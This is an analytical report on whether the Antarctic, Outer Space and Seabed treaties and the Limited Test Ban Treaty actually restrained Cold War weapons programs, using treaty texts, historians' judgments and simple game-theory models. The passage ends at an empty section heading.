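# Whether Cold War treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed restrained real military programs or codified disinterest

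## The treaties and the question they raise

Between 1959 and 1971 the United States, the Soviet Union and a growing number of other governments agreed to keep some or all weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the ocean floor. These agreements are domain-closing treaties, meaning that each bars weapons from a whole place before anyone has widely deployed them there. The related *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), better known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, outlaws nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It ruled out exploding a nuclear device in space or under the sea, but it does not close any place to weapons.

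No missile battery sits on the Moon today, and no navy has a known nuclear arsenal on the ocean floor, but it is harder to tell whether the treaties deserve the credit. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, an overview by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes President Richard Nixon's hope in 1969 that a seabed agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Critics answer that there was no race to prevent, and that the bans only wrote down decisions the parties had already made for their own reasons. This report calls that view codified disinterest. Good compliance can't settle the argument, because states tend to sign bans they would have kept anyway, a selection effect that affects all the evidence on the subject. Settling it would take evidence of restraint, meaning a program that ended, shrank, changed or never began because of a treaty.

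### Missiles, satellites and deterrence around 1960

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can send a nuclear warhead through space to another continent in roughly half an hour. The warhead travels too slowly to enter orbit, but the same kind of rocket can put a lighter load, such as a satellite, into orbit. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched both an ICBM and a satellite with one basic rocket design. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, Moscow rejected Western proposals that year to reserve space for peaceful and scientific purposes because it was preparing for both launches. The United States orbited its first satellite in January 1958 and recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960. That November the submarine *George Washington* left on the first patrol with Polaris missiles, which carried nuclear warheads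 and could be fired from underwater.

Deterrence is the idea that a government will not attack if it expects a ruinous reply. It therefore depends on how many weapons would survive the enemy's first strike. In 1960 survival was a real worry because bombers stood on known airfields and the early ICBMs were slow to prepare and easy to hit. A missile hidden at sea was much safer. In principle, so was a missile on the ocean floor or a bomb in a distant orbit, which is largely why anyone considered putting weapons there. But these schemes had to compete with submarines and, soon afterwards, with ICBMs in hardened underground silos. Nor was there a general shortage of weapons. US President John F. Kennedy said in his July 1963 *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) that each side could destroy the human race several times over.

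### What each treaty bans and what it leaves alone

Antarctica got the broadest ban. Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". It uses the words "such as" to introduce bases, fortifications, maneuvers and the testing of any type of weapon as examples, so the ban also covers military measures nobody had thought of in 1959. Soldiers and military equipment may still come for research or any other peaceful purpose. Article V prohibits the disposal of radioactive waste and all nuclear explosions, including those for science or engineering. If the main parties all join a wider agreement on nuclear explosions, the rules of that agreement will apply in Antarctica instead. The treaty covers everything south of 60 degrees south, including ice shelves, but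 doesn't change rights on the high seas, so a missile submarine can legally sail those waters.

Article I of the Limited Test Ban Treaty instead bans an act. The parties may not carry out a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. They may explode devices underground, provided that no radioactive debris drifts beyond their own borders. They also may not help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. The treaty does not limit how many weapons a state builds or where it puts them, so it would have allowed a nuclear bomb in orbit as long as the bomb never exploded. Kennedy told the Senate in August 1963 that the treaty would neither halt production nor reduce stockpiles. He later assured senators, in reply to a suggestion from former President Eisenhower, that it "in no way limits" a president's authority to use nuclear weapons in defense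 of the country and its allies. The Soviet government read the text the same way. When China criticized it for signing, it replied that it could still test underground, enlarge its stockpile and use the weapons in a war. That reply came up in the American ratification debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

For space, the important provision is Article IV of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), which turned an earlier United Nations appeal, Resolution 1884 of 1963, into a binding commitment. It is much narrower than the ban on weapons in space that people often remember, and its two paragraphs set up different regimes.

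The first paragraph covers all of space. The parties may not send into Earth orbit any object that carries a nuclear weapon or another weapon of mass destruction. They also may not keep such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them elsewhere in space. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, but according to the Arms Control Association, the term is usually read to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The second paragraph is far stricter but covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. It reserves them "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases, installations and fortifications, the testing of any type of weapon, and military maneuvers. As in Antarctica, military personnel may take part in peaceful work.

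Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state may not test weapons on the Moon, but it may put conventional weapons in orbit. It may also fly spy satellites and send nuclear-armed ICBMs through space, since a missile in transit is not stationed there. In the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Military Uses of*, the legal scholar Erin Pobjie reports that the drafting records indicate the negotiators deliberately left the void between celestial bodies out of the "peaceful purposes" clause. The Arms Control Association notes that some analysts read the treaty's many references to peaceful use as a ban on every weapon in space. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because the "peaceful purposes" clause names only the Moon and other celestial bodies. Pobjie also describes a dispute over what "peaceful" means. One camp takes it to mean non-military and cites the Antarctic precedent, while the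 other takes it to mean non-aggressive and cites how states have behaved since the treaty.

The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) is narrower still. Under Article I, the parties may not "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or beneath the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone twelve miles wide. The ban also covers structures, launching installations and other facilities "specifically designed" for storing, testing or using such weapons. Inside the twelve-mile zone, the ban binds every party except the coastal state, and it does not apply to the seabed under that state's territorial waters. An ally could therefore host another country's weapons there. The U.S. Department of State had already told its diplomats, in *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), that the American draft left open the option of putting weapons in allies'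 territorial waters with their consent.

Ordinary military uses of the seabed remain legal, including the fixed listening devices that track submarines, which the United States regarded as essential to its defense, according to FAS. Missile submarines are also outside the ban because they move through the water and are not emplaced on the bottom. The U.S. Department of State set out the American position in *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State to the Mission* (1969) that a submersible counts as a ship even when it is anchored to the seabed or resting on it. Vehicles that can move only while touching the seabed were not exempt.

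The treaties also differ in how a party can check on the others and in how it can leave.

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Checking on other parties | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | December 1, 1959 | June 23, 1961 | Observers may enter any station at any time; flights over any area | No general right; exits arise only through the amendment procedure |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | No inspection clause | Three months' notice, if "extraordinary events" threaten supreme interests |
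| Outer Space Treaty | January 27, 1967 | October 10, 1967 | Visits to stations on the Moon and other bodies, with notice and on a reciprocal basis; no right to inspect objects in orbit | One year's notice, with no reason required |
| Seabed Treaty | February 11, 1971 | May 18, 1972 | Observation without interference, then consultation, then the UN Security Council | Three months' notice, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" |

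Many countries have joined these treaties. *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, lists 126 parties to the test ban and 116 to the space treaty at the start of 2025. Latvia and Malaysia joined the space treaty during that year, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, bringing the total to 118. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 58 parties to the Antarctic agreement as of January 2026, half of them with a seat at the meetings that govern the continent. These numbers are very little evidence of restraint, because most of the countries on the lists never had the means to put a bomb in orbit and gave up no real capability by agreeing not to.

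### How far a weapon had come

"The military had plans for it" can mean almost anything, so it helps to sort weapons by program stage:

- **Paper study.** Staff officers or a contractor write a report on whether the thing would work and what it would cost. Nobody builds anything.
- **Funded development.** The weapon has a budget and engineers who design and build hardware for it.
- **Test.** Somebody launches, fires or explodes the hardware, or a working part of it.
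- **Deployment.** Armed forces hold the weapon ready for use.

Large militaries commission studies of many things they will never buy, so a treaty that ended a paper study may have required no sacrifice from its parties, unlike one that took a deployed weapon out of service.

The bans apply at different stages of a weapons program. The test ban stops a nuclear weapon at the testing stage, if the test has to take place in the air, in space or under water. The orbital clause of the space treaty applies only when the weapon is stationed in orbit. None of the four agreements forbids studies or laboratory development at home. A government could have designed, built and stored an orbital bomb without violating Article IV.

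### Three possible verdicts

A ban may have ended a program. This verdict requires that a program existed, preferably with funding, and that the treaty caused its end. The best evidence would be a cancellation after the signing, with documents from the time in which officials gave the treaty as the reason. Dates alone can mislead. A program that ended a year after a treaty may have been cancelled because it cost too much, while one that ended a year before may have been cancelled because officials expected the ban and stopped funding something they would soon have to scrap.

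Or the ban may have closed off an option that a state might otherwise have taken up. This is the hardest verdict to prove, because it concerns weapons that nobody built. It would help to find evidence that a state wanted the weapon only if its rival had it or seemed likely to get it. Two governments in that position might both forgo deployment under a treaty and both deploy without one, even though neither was keen. The U.S. Department of State made a related argument to its allies in May 1969, when it warned that agreement on the seabed might become impossible "once deployments had started". The department was promoting its own draft, so the warning shows what officials were prepared to argue but falls well short of showing that deployments were on the way.

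The remaining possibility is that the ban recorded a decision already made. If so, the evidence should show that the program had been abandoned, or had never got beyond planning, for reasons unrelated to any treaty, such as that it cost too much, was too inaccurate, or did a job that a submarine did better. It should also show that the people who would have run the program offered little resistance to the ban.

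It therefore matters who objected, because a military service that resists a clause reveals something about what it values, as does a government that insists on exemptions. In that same May 1969 cable, the U.S. Department of State explained that its draft covered only fixed weapons, "thus protecting option of deploying mobile systems if required in future". It added that a three-mile coastal band, the width it then favored, would leave enough room for research and development. These exemptions suggest some interest in seabed weapons, since people with none don't usually bother to preserve the option of deploying them, though a critic can fairly say that the treaty was drawn around everything the United States cared about. Objections also need careful interpretation, because a general may oppose a harmless ban simply out of fear of the next one.

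The most telling evidence is probably what governments did when their interest returned. The selection effect is strongest at signing, because governments sign only if they can accept the terms. Twenty years later, a different government with new technology or a new enemy may want exactly what its predecessors gave up. It can withdraw, which takes at most a year's notice outside Antarctica, stretch the treaty's wording, or build something just beyond its terms. If it does none of these and goes without the weapon, and the treaty is among its reasons, that is about as close to proof of restraint as this history is likely to offer. If no government ever wants the weapon again, there is no way to run this test.

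The question has to be answered program by program. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty alone covers bombs in orbit, bases on the Moon and weapons tests on its surface. Washington and Moscow may have had different reasons for forgoing each one, so the same sentence could record one side's lack of interest and restrain the other.

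## The case that the treaties banned only what no one wanted

President Nixon hoped that a seabed agreement would stop an arms race before it began and, according to FAS, said the Antarctic and space treaties had already done so. The historian Walter McDougall disagreed about space. In *... the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), his Pulitzer Prize-winning political history of the space age, he judged the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. He wrote that diplomats had celebrated as if, without it, astronauts and cosmonauts "armed with flags, ray guns, and theodolites [surveying instruments]" would have fought a colonial war on the Moon. Stephen Buono quotes both remarks in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, and thinks the sarcasm was fair.

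McDougall worked from American and European archives, interviews with participants and newly declassified papers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's page on *The Heavens and the Earth*. He was writing during the fight over Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defenses that included weapons in orbit, when the idea of space as a sanctuary seemed especially doubtful. His verdict covers only arms. He credited the treaty with opening space to developing countries and helping space technology develop in an orderly way.

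Skeptics, as Buono summarizes them, argue that putting weapons in space was technically hard in the 1960s and that the ground remained the cheapest and most efficient place from which to launch a nuclear warhead. If that engineering comparison, examined later, holds, Washington and Moscow gave up an inferior weapon and were praised for it. On this view the treaty also had symbolic value, because it showed that the two governments could still reach agreements during the Vietnam War. Many scholars go further and conclude that neither would have signed if the technology had been ready. The Senate's 88–0 vote for the treaty is consistent with this view, but one would also expect a unanimous vote for a popular treaty that gave up something valuable.

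But "no one wanted" is too strong. Buono describes a US Air Force with substantial ambitions for space in the decade after Sputnik, and argues that hedging with advanced weapons projects seemed plausible, even advisable, at the time. Some officers plainly wanted these weapons. A critic has to mean that nobody with the power to fund them wanted them enough to do so, which can be checked against the budgets and decisions for each program.

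### Rivals who agree

The political scientist Everett Dolman, in *Astropolitik* (2002), judges motives more harshly than McDougall does. He writes that the United States saw the Soviet Union challenging its lead in space and wanted to prevent any other country from carving out an empire there. He calls the treaty "a slick diplomatic maneuver" that gave the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. He says the negotiations sank into "a perverse competition of who could out-cooperate whom".

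Buono lists Dolman among the skeptics, next to McDougall, but Dolman's reading doesn't really support codified disinterest. If the treaty checked Soviet expansion, it made a difference to the Soviet Union. Dolman also holds that whoever controls low orbit controls the space near Earth, and that whoever controls that region dominates the planet. It would be odd for him to think that a treaty closing part of the region to weapons gave away nothing. Dolman denies that the agreement came from a new spirit of cooperation, and he may well be right, but a government can sign for selfish reasons and still be bound. The expansion he has in mind is also partly territorial, since the treaty bars national claims to the Moon, so his argument bears only indirectly on weapons.

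The strategist Colin Gray made the general argument in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), which claimed that arms control had never worked and never could. His sardonic motto for the twentieth century was "If peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Sibylle Bauer summarizes his paradox as arms control being impossible when it is needed and unnecessary when it is possible. According to the book's description on LibraryCat, this is because the more strongly nations are motivated to fight one another, the less interest they have in limiting arms.

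Gray extended this pessimism to space in his preface to Dolman's book, where he considered protecting satellites by treaty. He pointed out that an anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) could be anything that impairs a space system, and that an attacker could target the ground stations and radio links as well as the satellite. He concluded that "as usual, formal measures of arms control could not work". He did not see the existing ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit as an exception.

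The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies for most of the years from 1959 to 1971, a period that included the Cuban missile crisis and most of the Vietnam War. If Gray is right, they must have given up little in anything they agreed on. The space and seabed treaties lend him some support, since they exempted the systems that the two militaries relied on.

But the paradox is hard to test, because it fits almost any outcome. If two hostile states sign a ban, a follower of Gray can call the ban trivial. If the ban turns out to matter, he can say that the states can't have been so hostile after all. To avoid this circularity, a researcher has to measure the hostility and the value of the weapon before looking at the treaty. The paradox also assumes that treaties only reflect political relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and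 the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* disputes this, arguing that the pursuit of restraint can itself create or reinforce better relations. If that happened even occasionally during the Cold War, some agreements were possible shortly before better relations made them unnecessary.

Alva Myrdal attacked superpower arms control from the opposite political direction. She ran Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, according to the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, and diplomats negotiated both the space treaty and the seabed treaty in those years. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she held the two superpowers equally responsible for the danger of nuclear war. According to the Kirkus review, she also accused the United States of starting the buildup and sabotaging several major openings for disarmament.

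Her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (Myrdal, 1982), explains what she thought real disarmament had to address. She argued that each superpower had been able to deal a decisive blow to the other's homeland since about 1960. Experts had put the number of missiles needed for deterrence at 100 to 200, and later at around 400. Any more, she argued, were unnecessary and made the world less stable. She also accused the great powers of building a "wall of silence" to keep smaller countries from influencing the talks.

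The lecture doesn't mention the seabed, but the 1971 treaty fails its standard, which is whether a treaty reduced a danger that already existed. The treaty removed no warheads, exempted the submarines already carrying nuclear missiles under the sea, and banned nuclear weapons from a place where neither side had put any. Gray would have expected nothing better from two enemies. Myrdal thought that real reductions were possible and blamed the two governments for avoiding them. A ban could fail her standard completely, though, and still keep a new danger from appearing.

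### Whether an empty treaty does harm

Some critics argue that even a treaty that banned nothing anyone wanted could do harm. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank whose analysts draw on Gray, argues that people who expect arms control to improve political relations end up protecting the process at the expense of its purpose. Washington then hesitates, it says, to denounce violations and keeps honoring the substance and "spirit" of an agreement that its opponent is breaking. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, the institute's vice president and a former senior Pentagon official, calls it naive to assume that arms control agreements can relieve tensions with adversaries.

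Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), writing with astronomy in mind, raise a milder version of the worry in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*. They fear that a new era of human activity in space is putting more pressure on the legal framework than it can take, and that the framework may fail before it adapts enough, which could leave people who rely on the treaty without protection. This warning concerns the treaty's future and is compatible with the treaty having been useful in the past.

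The charge of false confidence is hard to sustain for the Cold War bans. Governments can hesitate over violations only if violations occur, and in the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes reported no known deviation from the Antarctic, space and seabed treaties in four decades. Nor did the space treaty visibly lull the two militaries. Buono finds that it did little to slow work on ASATs, particle beams and weapons that destroy their targets by collision during the 1970s and 1980s. Governments that trusted the treaty to keep space peaceful would have had little reason to do this work. Critics can cite the same evidence to show how much military competition the treaty left untouched, but they can't easily use it to argue that the treaty made governments complacent. The treaty may still have given the public false confidence, since people often remember it as broader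 than it is.

Critics also argue that the two years spent negotiating the seabed treaty took some of negotiators' time and presidents' attention away from missiles. This is plausible, but these treaties don't seem to have displaced much other work. Between the space treaty of 1967 and the seabed treaty's entry into force in May 1972, the same governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty and negotiated most of their first limits on strategic missiles. The historian Hal Brands, whom Buono cites, even argues that ratifying the space treaty created the atmosphere that made these larger agreements possible. Neither argument is conclusive, because missed opportunities and improvements in atmosphere are both hard to measure.

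### Why good compliance proves little

The most careful version of the critique comes from a political science paper that is not mainly about weapons, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). In the early 1990s Chayes and Chayes, Oran Young and other scholars had noticed that states generally keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, weak administrations or unexpected changes, and that talking problems through works better than threats. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed that states generally comply but rejected those conclusions.

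They explained the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any damage, so she attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the orchestras with less practice switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Because of this selection effect, a clean compliance record may mostly reflect how easy the treaty was to keep.

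To correct for it, Downs and colleagues proposed looking at a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is close to what this report calls restraint, but restraint refers to what actually changed rather than what a treaty requires.

Their model shows why shallow treaties need so little enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Each would like to keep its own tariffs high whatever the other does, but both prefer a world where both tariffs are low to one where both are high. (Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.) The countries agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other responds by suspending cooperation for a while. The agreement holds only if the gain from cheating once is no bigger than the benefits lost during the punishment:

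gain from cheating ≤ benefit per period × (d + d² + ... + dⁿ)

Here n is the number of punishment periods and d is the value today of a unit of benefit one period from now, which is set at 0.95. The bracket comes to about 1.85 with two periods of punishment and 19 with endless punishment. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent tariff cut, but even endless punishment can't protect a cut larger than about 37 percent.

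So if states can't or won't punish cheating, they will tend to sign only shallow treaties, and then keep them. The evidence outside security looks broadly consistent with this. Downs and colleagues found that enforcement grew stronger as international trade rules and European integration came to demand more of governments. They also describe violations by several parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an ambitious arms treaty that limited the size of warships but lacked strong enforcement. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced.

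A compliance rate can be a misleading measure of a treaty's effect. Suppose governments could build ten new weapons, and they ban the three they want least. Without the ban, each of the three would have had a 10 percent chance of being built. If nobody builds them after the ban, compliance is perfect, but the ban has prevented only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 weapons on average.

Now suppose they had instead banned three weapons that each had a 90 percent chance of being built, and that governments broke the ban half the time. Governments would have built 2.7 of these weapons on average without the ban and 1.5 with it. Despite its terrible record, this treaty would have prevented 1.2 weapons, four times as many as the treaty with the perfect record.

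The clean record is only weak evidence that the easy ban worked. If the ban had no effect and the three decisions were independent, there would still be a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that nobody built any of the weapons. Somebody who began with even odds that the ban either worked perfectly or did nothing should end up only 58 percent confident that it worked. The record doesn't support the critics either, because it is slightly more likely under an effective treaty than under an empty one.

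### From the average treaty to a particular one

Downs and colleagues applied their argument to the Antarctic, space and seabed treaties by name. They wrote that when the superpowers signed, neither had cost-effective plans for major weapons in these places or a strategic mission that seemed to require them. The treaties therefore committed both sides to go on as before, which would explain why no violation was reported in four decades.

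This criticism of compliance statistics succeeds. The absence of banned weapons from the seabed doesn't show that states will keep a ban on something they badly want. But the selection effect doesn't show that these particular treaties were shallow. That claim rests on the statement about plans, which the article makes in passing, without going through the programs. The statement also depends heavily on the term "cost-effective". Governments have paid for plenty of weapons that were not cost-effective, and a project could have reached funded development, or even a test, before anyone settled whether it was worth the money.

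The yardstick has a deeper problem. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so the paper suggests estimating it from the situation at signing or the trend in the years before. That works tolerably well for tariffs or pollution, which already exist and can go down. But a treaty that closes a domain is meant to act before deployment, so the measure almost automatically gives it an effect of zero. The seabed would be empty at signing and afterwards whether the treaty had headed off a huge arms race or nothing at all. The paper admits that the measure is crude and sees no reason to think it biased, but for preventive bans it is clearly biased toward finding no effect.

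The 10 percent in the example has a similar problem, because it treats each government's interest in a weapon as fixed. A government may want the weapon only if its rival seems likely to get it, in which case their decisions depend on each other. The average number of weapons prevented could still be 0.3, but it might come from a 10 percent chance that all three would have been built. The critics count weapons without considering how dangerous they would have been, and preventing even a small chance of an arms race may justify a treaty that requires governments to give up little.

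Downs and colleagues were more cautious than people who use their argument to claim that such treaties are worthless. They allowed that tangible reassurance about a rival's intentions has value. They also thought each superpower probably expected the other to retaliate in kind against a dramatic breach, so there may have been more enforcement than the texts provide for. But they denied that these treaties involved the kind of cooperation that ending major weapons programs or slashing defense budgets would have required. A treaty that fell well short of that could still have stopped some military activity.

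Depth can also change after signing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against missiles at a time when, according to Downs and colleagues, neither side had the technology or the budget for a major system, so it required little of them at first. As the technology improved, the gap widened between what the United States might have built and what the treaty allowed, and in 1996 Downs and colleagues thought the strain was already showing. The treaty's central purpose stayed the same, but an American president came to want to escape it, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

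## The case that the treaties held back an arms competition

Defenders of the treaties argue that a state sometimes wants a weapon only because its rival has it or seems likely to get it. The orbital bomb, a nuclear weapon that would circle the Earth until a command brought it down, may have been a poor substitute for a missile in a silo, as critics say. But Washington and Moscow could still have deployed such bombs if each had believed the other was about to.

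The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* says the superpowers' aim in the Outer Space Treaty was partly "foreclosing unattractive avenues for military competition". A critic would take the word "unattractive" as a sign that neither side wanted to compete there anyway. A defender would answer that frightened governments fairly often enter competitions they find unattractive, and that a treaty can help them stay out when neither side wants to compete.

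### When fear is enough to start a race

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below illustrate how one government might rate each outcome, and its rival rates them the same way.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Government does not build** | 0 | −5 |
| **Government builds** | −1 | −3 |

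Suppose a weapon costs 3. Being the only state with it is worth 2, for a net loss of 1, while being the only state without it means losing 5.

A government does best by abstaining if it knows its rival will abstain (0 rather than −1), and by building if it knows its rival will build (−3 rather than −5). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to keep an agreement for as long as it believes the other will, unlike in the prisoners' dilemma on which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom base their argument.

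Governments rarely know what a rival will do, so let p be the chance that the rival builds. The expected results are:

not building: −5p

building: −3p − 1 × (1 − p) = −1 − 2p

Building is the better choice when −1 − 2p is greater than −5p, or when p is above one third. So a government that would much prefer a world without the weapon, and thinks its rival will probably abstain, will still build it if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will build. In this game, a treaty restrains a government if it keeps that estimate below one third when it would otherwise have gone higher. The treaty makes no difference if the estimate would have been 5 percent anyway, or if it is still 60 percent after everyone has signed.

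These payoffs are one case of the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004). In that model, neither government knows how strongly financial, political or moral concerns would discourage the other from building the weapon. Each must therefore allow for a small chance that its rival would build no matter what, and that small chance can lead to much greater fear on both sides.

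For example, suppose the loss from falling behind is still 5, but the weapon's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and sole possession is worth only 0.2. A government would build regardless of its rival only if its cost were below 0.2, which has a 5 percent chance. But a government facing a 5 percent risk that its rival will build will itself build if its cost is below 0.44, which has an 11 percent chance. The rival can work this out too, so the risk rises to 18 percent, then 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100. Both governments therefore build, although 95 percent of the possible governments would not have built if they had trusted their rival not to.

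The spiral depends on a lot of uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström show that it can stop if governments with low costs are rare enough, and that it can't take hold if both sides are certain of one government's preferences. In the early space age, there was reason for uncertainty. According to Stephen Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, the CIA concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to pursue orbital bombardment with the technology then available, but rated its own ability to identify Soviet military space programs as "poor".

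In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future and that the United States had no program to do so. He added that nothing would stimulate a Soviet effort more than an American one, and that if the Soviets did put weapons in space, the United States would follow. The new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) warned of a "multiplier effect", in which each weapon prompts a countermeasure, which prompts a modified weapon, and so on. It did not want either side to begin what it called a "grim game" in space.

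Gilpatric's speech is weaker evidence than it looks. Buono places it at the start of a campaign to present the American space program as peaceful, and a deputy secretary of defense could hardly have announced that the United States would do nothing if the Soviets armed first. The speech shows that the declared policy was to respond if they did. Whether Washington would have carried out that threat would have depended on how useful the weapon looked then.

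Not everyone agreed that both sides would lose by building. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Baliga and Sjöström credit with the first clear statement of the spiral argument, complained that opponents of bombs in orbit had not considered them on their merits. He thought such bombs might make Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, less sure of getting away with a surprise attack. If Schelling was right, −3 is too low a figure for the outcome in which both sides build, and a treaty that averted this outcome prevented less harm than its supporters believed.

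### The ideal of space as a sanctuary

The game takes the payoffs as given and does not explain why weapons in orbit would count as a loss. Buono attributes this to cost and engineering, but also to politics and an old ideal. In an essay published by the American Historical Association (2020), he traces the ideal to rocket engineers and spaceflight enthusiasts of the 1920s, who hoped to keep war and imperialism out of space. Later writers called this treating space as a sanctuary.

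By 1963, in Buono's account, the public had absorbed enough of this ideal to make bombs in orbit embarrassing. Lyndon Johnson called space an "island of peace", and a government that had talked this way would look hypocritical if it put warheads there. The United States also wanted to keep flying spy satellites, which the Soviet Union had long denounced as a violation of its sovereignty. A ban on bombs helped American officials argue that a satellite could be military without being aggressive. Moscow dropped its objections in the summer of 1963, partly because its own spy satellites were becoming useful, and Buono considers this tacit acceptance the Americans' biggest gain. Finally, both governments feared that weapons in orbit would upset a balance of terror that was already hard to manage.

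Buono thinks it reasonable to speculate that, without agreed principles in the late 1960s, rivalry might have pushed governments to arm space as the US Air Force had imagined. He even argues that stifling the Air Force's ambitions helped cool Soviet military activity in space for a time.

Much of this evidence explains American motives better than it shows what the treaty changed. Buono reports that in 1958 Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles forbade the Air Force to include bombardment satellites in its plans, even though two generals objected that the Soviets might explore them. Washington was therefore holding back nine years before it signed a treaty and five years before it promised anything at the United Nations. A critic can say that the treaty recorded a decision already made, but indifference doesn't fully explain that decision if it was partly meant to avoid provoking a competitor.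 The Soviet half of the argument is weaker, and Buono concedes that it is debatable how far the treaty affected Soviet thinking about the orbital missile Moscow was then testing.

Hal Brands argues that the Outer Space Treaty helped make later arms agreements possible, a claim that hardly depends on what happened in space. In Buono's summary, Brands sees the treaty as part of a successful campaign by the Johnson administration against the arms race. Some participants hoped the treaty would have such an effect. In August 1966, Secretary of State Dean Rusk pressed his negotiators to finish quickly, partly to show that the superpowers could cooperate "even in the face of the Vietnam conflict". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, called the finished treaty a good omen for the non-proliferation talks.

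But those talks were already under way, and both governments had strong reasons of their own to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If Brands is right, the treaty could have helped to limit missiles on the ground without restraining anything in orbit, so his view is compatible with McDougall's.

### What a promise costs to break

Besides affecting what each side believes about the other, the treaty may make the banned weapon politically harder to build. A later government that wants the weapon has to abandon or violate the treaty in front of allies and voters. Without the treaty, a budget request would have been enough.

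Suppose that breaking out of the ban lowers a government's payoff by 1 in the game above. The payoff is now −2 for building alone and −4 for building together, and the threshold rises from one third to two thirds. If the penalty disappears when the rival has also built, because nobody blames a government for responding in kind, the threshold rises only to one half. Even a fairly small penalty can make a government much slower to act on its fears.

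An exchange in October 1963 shows how this might work. Washington and Moscow were preparing a declaratory ban on bombs in orbit, a public commitment without inspection or the force of a treaty. The American side had proposed banning "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons". According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, this wording came from a concern, apparently in the Department of Defense, to keep the option of nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit. Rusk insisted that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons. If the United States meant to give any other answer, he said, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". The representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

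By the end of the meeting, the United States could not pursue a weapon that some officials had wanted to keep possible without withdrawing from a public commitment, which made reversing course somewhat harder. It is less clear how much anyone gave up. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, admitted at the same meeting that nobody had a clear idea why the interpretation needed to stay open. Critics can cite that admission when defenders argue that the ban closed off a military option.

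The meeting also illustrates how a ban can weaken a weapon's supporters at home. Military projects often survive for years because an office keeps a small budget and waits for a more sympathetic president. Once a ban is in force, that office has to justify spending on a weapon the government has promised not to deploy, and its opponents in government can cite that promise. Buono records that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate in 1967 that a treaty would bring "psychological and world opinion factors" to bear on any state that thought of violating it.

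Arms control also created officials whose job was to argue for it. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, James Goodby, who worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), uses the test ban talks of 1961 to 1963 to show what a small agency with direct access to the president can do. ACDA also had considerable influence on the orbital ban. According to a 1962 memo from Carl Kaysen to the Secretary of State and others, Kennedy reviewed comments from the Joint Chiefs, who had objected to a separate ban in space, and then approved the ACDA director's recommendations for one.

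But Kennedy overruled the Joint Chiefs a year before any ban existed. The weapon's supporters were already losing, so the ban may have been more a result of their weakness than its cause. A better test would be whether officials used the treaty to stop a later attempt to revive a banned program.

### Why believe a promise that nobody can check?

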